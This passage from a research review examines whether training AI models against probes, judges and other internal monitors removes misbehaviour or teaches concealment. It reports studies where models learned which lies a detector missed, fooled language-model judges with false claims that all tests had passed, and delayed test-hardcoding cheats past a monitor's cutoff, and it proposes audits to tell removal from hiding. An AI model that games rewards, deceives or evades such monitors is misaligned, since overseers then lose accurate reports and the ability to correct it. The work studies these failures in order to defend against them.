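The fresh probes in these studies also used fixed collections of labeled text. Their results show that a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when it processes examples of each, but not that a probe would catch harmful text that the model itself writes. This limitation matters most for dishonesty, because the labeled examples came from models that had been told to lie, and a lie that a model tells for its own reasons might be represented differently inside the model.

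### Does the damage spread to other monitors?

In the harm experiments by Fel and colleagues, training through a probe at layer 19 damaged old probes from about layer 6 onward, because the gradient also changes the layers below the probe. An old probe kept in reserve at one of those layers would therefore have been a poor backup. In the experiment by Wehner and Fritz, however, the penalty barely affected held-out probes at the same layer, whose AUC was 0.947 with the penalty and 0.957 without it.

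Monitors that read text can also fail together. Wong and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks with a penalty from a language-model judge. The judge's accuracy dropped by 43% as the model learned what fooled it. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. Explanations and printed claims that all tests had passed fooled more than one judge.

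The damage to a monitor also depends on what the penalty targets. Preference training had made one language model more sycophantic, so Fel and colleagues penalized how much its preferences depended on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level. The AUC of the original sycophancy direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly trained probe scored perfectly. This supports their proposal to penalize the use of a signal, although a gradient still passed through the model's internals.

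### How good the detector is, and how far the model may move

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the largest study of lie detectors in training, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and fitted a linear lie detector on 5% of them. They then simulated human raters who like lies unless the detector exposes them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time.

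If the detector catches a share d of all lies, a lie chosen at random is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying at random earns a higher average reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. If it catches 70%, a random lie earns −0.1 on average. Yet when the detector caught about 70% of lies or fewer, models trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time, because they had learned which lies it missed. When it caught more than 90%, they were mostly honest.

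Part of the reason is that a separate reward model, trained on the raters' choices, guided the reinforcement learning. When the detector was very good, those choices included few successful lies for the reward model to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave gave a reward model the true point values, the final models generally lied more at the same detection rate. Training with a more capable reward model might therefore require a better detector to produce the same honesty.

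The training method made a large difference. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers without having it write new ones, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. A model that never tries out new answers has less chance to discover what gets past the detector.

The limit on how far training could move the model also mattered. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, called KL regularization, for assigning probabilities to text that differ from those of a reference model. Here the reference model was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty cut lying from as much as 95% to about 25%, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study by the research group FAR.AI. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught 91%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that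 leading developers could rely on a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models increasingly uses weak KL penalties or none.

The study is less informative about auditing. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations as it read the trained model's answers, so the results don't show whether a probe on the trained model's own activations would have worked. In one model that lied 93% of the time, almost all answers scored just below the threshold for flagging a lie, but many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy calls the technique potentially powerful but risky and says developers need good validation to know whether it has worked.

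### Whether honesty pays

Cundy and Gleave left their model an incentive to lie, since an undetected lie was always the best strategy. Prasad and colleagues gave their model an easier alternative, because it could earn a good reward by retracting a doubtful claim even if it didn't know the right answer.

The headline result was 58% fewer hallucinations, measured with the probes running while the model wrote. The probes flagged claims, the model drafted 32 responses to each flag, and the probes helped to choose one. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting these corrections into the text, which made the rest of the answer more careful, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the model hallucinating less on its own. With the same flags and insertions but no training, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations.

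After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on those of the frozen copy that had supplied the reward. The probe that flags claims was not used in the reward. In the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. The 56% figure was measured only on the trained model, so it doesn't show whether training made the probe worse. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probes, but they accept that more training could change this.

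Wong and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucinations with a probe, in a task where models wrote short biographies. The reward depended on the number of facts as well as their accuracy, so models could raise it by inventing details. A simple probe penalty had no effect, and an improved version cut hallucinations by only about 9 percentage points. The probe had caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of the hallucinations that emerged. The contrast between the two studies is what one would expect if having an acceptable alternative matters, though they used different models and probes.

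To measure how training on coding tasks affected the probe, Wong and colleagues gave the same text to the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1. After training with a penalty from a general-purpose probe, the score was 0.24 lower on average, even though no gradient had passed through the probe. Under a reward-only penalty, the old probe continued to work much better on Fel and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, which had an honest strategy that it could learn almost perfectly. In the coding tasks, most runs continued to cheat, so lowering the probe score continued to increase their reward.

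But an acceptable alternative doesn't fully protect the probe. Wong and colleagues built a second probe from cheating they had seen in three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the models neither cheated nor shifted the probe's scores. In seven new runs, the probe still largely suppressed cheating, but its scores on the same text fell by 0.32. So a probe can lose accuracy while the model behaves well, and developers who looked only at behavior wouldn't notice.

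A safer way to use the probe, called screening, is to drop flagged answers from training without penalizing the model for them. Screening left the probe's scores on the same text unchanged, which suggests that the penalty, and not reinforcement learning in general, had caused the shift. But screened models could still learn to write cheating answers that the probe had misjudged from the start. Making the penalty stronger suppressed more cheating, but with the largest penalty, scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only incorrect answers.

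### What is known about circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

No published study seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to fit a harm probe on an ordinary model, apply circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, and run the same probe again. Zou and colleagues compared harm probes with circuit breakers as rival defenses, but they report no test of those probes on the circuit-broken model.

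The rerouting loss doesn't determine whether a probe trained before circuit breaking will still work. Even if the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, both can have the same value along the direction the probe measures. Circuit breaking also often produces longer activations, which could push the probe's score sharply up or down. The probe might therefore fail, or it might respond more strongly than before.

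A fresh probe should distinguish harmful from harmless text more easily, because the defense makes the two look very different inside the model. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports the closest measurement, for a defense that pushes harmful activations toward random noise. Fresh harm probes fitted on 15,000 question-and-answer pairs found only slightly less information about harmfulness in the defended model than in the original. The models of Libon and colleagues, whose broken text resembles the output of models trained with circuit breakers, also remained readable to fresh probes. Neither result covers circuit breakers themselves or shows what would happen to a probe already in use.

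For latent adversarial training, the available evidence concerns refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) found that refusal was still easy to locate after this training. They also found that directions computed from other versions of Llama 2 were worse at switching refusal off than the trained model's own. If harm probes follow the same pattern, probes made before the training would lose accuracy and probes made after it would work. But a direction that controls refusal isn't a monitor for harm, so this is only a guess.

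Auditors would most need a monitor to catch the harmful answers that get past the defense. A new probe trained on rerouted activations might learn to detect only that the circuit breaker has fired, and would then miss every attack that the circuit breaker missed. A probe trained before the defense was added might do better on those answers, because their activations may still resemble the original model's. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of probe on them.

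## Tests that would tell removal from hiding

After training a model on its internals, developers usually report that the model misbehaves less often and that the monitor fires less often. They would see both results whether training had removed the behavior or had removed only some of it and taught the model to hide the rest, because a monitor fires less often both when there is less misbehavior to catch and when it misses more of it.

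*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses Bayes' rule to show how good results can make both explanations more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers initially see a 50% chance that a model is aligned, a 40% chance that it schemes in ways their monitor would catch, and a 10% chance that it schemes too well to be caught. If training eliminates only the schemers that the monitor can catch, the chance that the model is aligned rises to 83%, and the chance that it is an undetectable schemer rises to 17%. The essay also includes a coefficient for how training generalizes, which this example omits.

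### Counting the failures that nobody catches

In another invented example, a model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 90 of the failures. Two training methods then produce models A and B, which each fail 20 times.

| | Failures | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Model A | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Model B | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Both models misbehave 80% less than before. To someone who sees only the alarms, B looks better, with 2 alarms against A's 18. But undetected failures have fallen from 10 to 2 in A and risen from 10 to 18 in B. If F is the number of failures and r is the share that the monitor catches, the undetected count is

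U = F · (1 − r)

With 20 failures, U stays below the original 10 only if the monitor still catches more than half of them.

The number of undetected failures is a better guide than the catch rate alone. Suppose a third model, C, fails 12 times and the monitor catches 2. C has 10 undetected failures, the same number as before training, so training may have eliminated most of the failures that were easy to catch and none of the others. The fall in the catch rate from 90% to 17% would, on its own, suggest concealment.

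Developers should compare the counts at the same rate of false alarms, since a monitor can avoid missing anything by flagging every answer. They should also publish the raw numbers, as Bakker and Anwar do in their coding tests by printing the number of cheating and honest answers beside each percentage. If a monitor catches 1 of 2 cheats in one run and 90 of 100 in another, the average of the two rates is 70%, even though it caught 89% of all the cheats.

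The hard part is finding the failures that the monitor missed, which takes an independent check. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows what can happen without one. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems where it could cheat by writing the answer to the one visible test into its code, and they used hidden tests to check whether the code worked. The model can cheat this way from the start, whereas an honest solution usually takes some reasoning, so they cut its reasoning short, made it answer at once, and penalized it if it had settled on its final answer unusually early.

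They trained six models, each with one of two versions of this penalty, and all six ended with a median score of zero, the lowest possible. Three of the models cheated in 9% to 16% of their answers and the other three in 88% to 94%, though runs with the same version differed only in their random seeds. The three that cheated most had learned to begin with generic remarks about planning, which delayed the cheat until after the cutoff. One of them opened all 128 of its test answers the same way.

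Zhou and Tao also trained three models with a probe whose score was near zero from the first recorded step. All three cheated at least 95% of the time. Before training, the probe had worked when it read the end of the code, but during training it read a later token, where its score was near zero whatever the model did. A near-zero score can therefore also mean that the probe never worked during training.

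The undetected count shows whether hidden failures have become more common, but not what has happened inside the model. That takes other tests, and ideally they would give these results:

| | Removal | Suppression | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe | Finds no more than in a model that never had the capability | Often finds the capability | Usually detects the behavior |
| Monitor of another kind | Silent | Silent | Fires |
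| Switching off the added weights | Nothing returns | The behavior returns | The old monitor works again |
| Relearning | As slow as learning for the first time | Faster | Hardly needed, since the model still uses the capability |

### Fresh and stronger probes

If the old probe failed only because the information moved, a newly trained probe should find it. But a model has to recognize a question about nerve agents to refuse it, so a probe that detects the topic doesn't show that the model has the information needed to make them. The new probe should instead look for information that only a capable model would have, such as which of four possible next steps is correct.

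When a linear probe finds nothing, *LEACE* (2023) makes it possible to say exactly how much that rules out. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. In the terms of V-information, the usable information is then zero for every linear reader. The paper also gives a formula that achieves this with the smallest possible change to the activations:

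r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation vector and μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes all linear information about the label.

The guarantee doesn't cover information that only a nonlinear probe can read. In the earlier example of two activations whose signs either agree or disagree, both classes already average zero, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe could still tell the classes apart.

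*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative when judged by how it ranks examples, as AUC does. Suppose harmless texts always score 0, while harmful ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both kinds average 0, so LEACE has nothing to erase, but a random harmful text outranks a harmless one 90% of the time.

An auditor could use LEACE to find out whether training has pushed information into a nonlinear form. The auditor would apply it to the activations of the original and defended models, then fit the same small neural network to each set. If the network does equally well on both, the nonlinear traces were probably there before the training. If it does much better on the defended model, training has probably moved the information into a form that linear probes can't read, as happened in the small network that Fel and colleagues studied.

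LEACE can also help show whether a model uses the information. The researchers applied it to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions made no difference. If developers scrubbed a harmful concept and the misbehavior continued, the model would probably be using a representation that linear probes miss. But parts of speech are a very broad concept, and the researchers say scrubbing still needs testing on narrower ones.

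Small choices in how a probe is used can also make it miss information that is there. Dingeto tested a Gemma-3 model instructed to hide its answers. The probe found the right answer 39% of the time from raw activations and 74% of the time when every dimension was on the same scale. In gemma-2-9b, it found the hidden answer 85% of the time at layer 24 of 43, but near the first and last layers it did little better than it did on questions the model couldn't answer.

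A probe built for one kind of hiding may miss another. Le and colleagues compared models instructed to answer wrongly with models fine-tuned to do so. The directions that marked the two kinds of hiding were nearly at right angles. A detector built for one kind had an average AUC of 0.42 on the other, slightly worse than guessing.

Stronger probes can have the opposite problem and seem to find knowledge the model doesn't have. A large classifier may learn to solve the task itself, using whatever information about the text the activations contain. Training the same classifier on activations from a model that never had the capability would show how much of its success comes from its own learning.

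### Monitors of another kind

A text monitor or a set of hidden tests can catch failures that a probe misses. For this purpose, the share of those failures it catches matters more than its overall accuracy. Two monitors that each catch 90% of failures would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same failures.

For model B, developers should therefore test the second monitor on the 18 failures that the first one missed. If it catches 16 of them, only 2 go undetected, as in model A, but if it catches only 2, 16 go undetected. Developers can't assume that the second monitor is as accurate as it was before training, since Aether's researchers found that training against one monitor can damage a very different one.

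Hidden tests are the most reliable check in this group, but they measure whether code works, not whether the model meant to cheat. Code with an honest mistake can also pass the visible test and fail the hidden ones. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs with heavy cheating, 86 of the 113 answers that passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones contained no hard-coded test answer, and the researchers don't know what the model was doing in them. A thorough enough cheat could also pass the hidden tests. To test for dishonesty, developers could ask questions that the model reliably answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, but lies told in response to such questions may not resemble the ones developers are most worried about.

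### Switching off the added weights

Defensive training often puts all its changes in an adapter, which developers can switch off. If the harmful behavior then returns, the adapter was blocking it.

As with Le and colleagues' circuit breaker, this is a weak test of what the defended model can do, because the result is almost guaranteed. It does show that anyone with the weights can undo the defense in seconds.

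The original model is more useful for checking how training changed the model's response to the same text. Like Wong and colleagues, developers can run both models on the same text, in this case text that the trained model wrote, and compare the old probe's scores. If the probe fires on the original's activations but not on the trained model's, training has changed how the model represents that text. If it fires on neither, either the trained model is behaving better or it has learned to write text that evades the probe, and developers need an independent check to tell which. The original may also fail to recognize a kind of misbehavior that the model learned only during training.

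### Relearning, measured against a model that was never taught

A relearning test needs a reference model that never had the capability, because retraining can teach it from scratch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 70% of questions about some hazardous subject correctly. After unlearning and a fixed amount of retraining, it scores 62%. A model that never learned the subject scores 35% after the same retraining. The share of the gap that the defended model has recovered is

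(62 − 35) / (70 − 35) = 27/35 ≈ 77%

Dividing 62 by 70 would have given 89%, which is too high because it counts what the retraining taught as knowledge that the model had kept. If the never-taught model had reached 60%, a score of 62% would be only a fifth of the way from there to the original model's 70%. Strictly, the original model should get the same retraining too, in case its score also rises.

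*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how large this correction can be. It reports relearning attacks on image classifiers trained without one of the classes in a standard image dataset. One attack typically raised their accuracy on the missing class from zero to about 66%. Without these classifiers for comparison, a similar result on an unlearned model would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

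A defended model can also relearn more slowly than a reference model that was never trained on the material. *UNO* (2025) reports this for image generators that had unlearned a handwritten digit, though those that had unlearned a feature of celebrity faces all relearned it more readily than the reference did. For the digit, the formula would give a recovered share below zero. A model can't have less of a capability than one that never had it, so something is probably obstructing the retraining, and a different attack might get past it. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model resisted retraining in this way while still having the capability.

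Whether a capability has been removed also depends on how much training it takes to regain it, which a single score doesn't show. If a model that was never taught the capability needs 10,000 training steps to reach 60% and the defended model needs 500, an attacker avoids 95% of the training. Researchers should therefore report the whole learning curve.

Researchers should also report what data they used for retraining. *BLUR* (2025) found that more knowledge returns when the retraining data overlaps more with the unlearned material. Retraining on harmless data is a weaker attack, but the result is easier to interpret. As *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out, harmless data ideally shouldn't teach the target knowledge to a model trained without it, so any recovery suggests that some of that knowledge was left over.

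Slow relearning is also becoming a training target. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the delay in relearning to guide unlearning. This could make models safer, but a long delay under the same attack would then be weaker evidence of removal, for the same reason that a probe that detects nothing is weaker evidence once the model has been trained against that probe.

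The greatest practical difficulty is getting the reference model. Peleg and colleagues say that training a large model from scratch without the target concept costs too much, so in practice there is "no true oracle." They used fictional authors invented by other researchers, and all ten of their models scored 0% on questions about these authors. Teaching a model invented facts makes a reference easy to get, because the original model never knew them. But Deeb and Roger found that such facts are often easier to remove than what a model learned in its original training. Lee and colleagues could train a proper reference because their language models had only 100 million weights.

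### One comparison for the whole dispute

Studies of these methods are hard to compare because each has its own model, task and amount of training. A better experiment would start with one model and one set of data and train five versions of it:

- with a penalty whose gradient passes through a probe
- with the same probe penalty, but only as part of the reward
- with representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method
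- with latent adversarial training
- with no signal from the internals, only a judge of outputs

The tests would require a model whose misbehavior researchers can count and a twin that never had the capability in question. Researchers could invent 200 flaws in an automatic grader and, for each flaw, a secret string of characters that exploits it. They would teach the strings to a small model during its original training and train its twin on the same texts without the strings. Any use of a string would clearly be misbehavior. For the relearning test, they could follow Deeb and Roger's design by retraining the model on 100 of the flaws and testing it on the other 100.

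All five versions would also go through the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks, once with a grader that rewards the exploits and once with one that doesn't. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a framework that makes a similar distinction for written reasoning. Before training begins, the framework classifies the reward for the reasoning and the reward for the output as aligned, unrelated or in conflict. It predicts that only conflicting rewards make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. The two graders would test whether something similar holds for activations.

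Researchers would have to match the five versions on visible behavior, for example by adjusting each method until its model fails in 20 of 1,000 runs and solves about as many problems honestly as the others. Using the same penalty weight for every method would not achieve this. Zhou and Tao used a weight of 1 throughout, but warn that equal weights don't mean equal pressure, because the penalties have different units and enter training in different ways. It would also be informative if a method couldn't reach 20 failures without ruining the model. After matching, the researchers would count undetected failures on new tasks and run the other tests.

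The version trained with no internal signal shows how much damage ordinary training does. That damage may not be zero, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can also hide bad behavior from a monitor.

Each version would need several runs. With three runs of each of two methods, even a perfect split, in which one method always leads to cheating and the other never does, would arise by chance 10% of the time. With five runs of each, the chance falls to 0.8%. Zhou and Tao's ten runs took about 200 chip-hours. At that rate, five versions with two graders and five runs each would take about 1,000 chip-hours, plus whatever the matching required.

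| Position | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep interpretability signals out of training | All four versions trained on internals hide more failures than the one trained on outputs | The versions trained with a probe hide no more failures than the one trained on outputs, even when exploits pay |
| Defensive objectives differ in kind | Rerouting and latent adversarial training hide few failures, while the probe penalties hide many | Rerouting or latent adversarial training hides as many failures as the probe penalties |
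| The conditions decide | Failures go undetected mainly when exploits pay | The results are the same whether or not exploits pay |

If only the version trained with a gradient through the probe turned out like model B, Mowshowitz's rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* would be too broad, but a narrower rule against such gradients would look sensible. If all five versions turned out like model B, including the one trained on outputs, Nanda would have a good case that training on internals doesn't deserve special suspicion.

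Relearning would test only whether rerouting removed the capability. If the rerouted model recovered 77% of the gap, rerouting would not have removed it, but auditors might still be able to monitor the model perfectly well. Defenders of circuit breakers could therefore be wrong about removal and still be right that the method doesn't hide the capability from auditors.

A reply to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a related experiment in 2026. Researchers would train a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment on AuditingBench, a benchmark for such methods. They would then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehavior. Repeating this for each method would show which ones fail together, and so which ones developers could safely reserve for checking models.

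This would let researchers measure which monitors are independent instead of guessing. But the second measurement is reliable only if enough misbehavior remains after training. If only five cases remain, each one changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

### Why a failed search proves less than a successful one

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a capability is equally likely to be present or absent, and a test finds it 60% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 2% of the time when it is absent. The chance that the capability is present is then 97% after a positive result and still 29% after a negative one.

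Repeating the test helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. In the largest of Le and colleagues' password-locked models, setting the activations to zero along the direction of the lock recovered 6% of the gap on average, while replacing them with the unlocked value along that direction recovered 94%. An auditor who knew only the first method could have repeated it many times and wrongly concluded that the model had little hidden capability.

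ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses an example of the same problem from mathematics. A quick test for whether a number n is prime is to pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of a, so trying more values never reveals that it isn't prime. Better tests can tell such numbers from primes, but mathematicians had to discover those tests.

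ARC, a research group that works on the theory of alignment, worries that a model could produce good-looking results by two different mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart. It knows of no clear example, but says this isn't very strong evidence that none exists. ARC's post gives about a 20% chance that some theorem guarantees a usable test. The LEACE paper raises the similar possibility that activations hold information in an encrypted form that nobody could feasibly read.

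Developers can make a negative result more convincing by first trying the test on a model known to hide the capability. That model should hide it in the way they are worried about, since a test that defeats a password lock may do nothing against a circuit breaker. If the test finds the capability in that model but not in the defended one, it has ruled out at least one way of hiding the capability.
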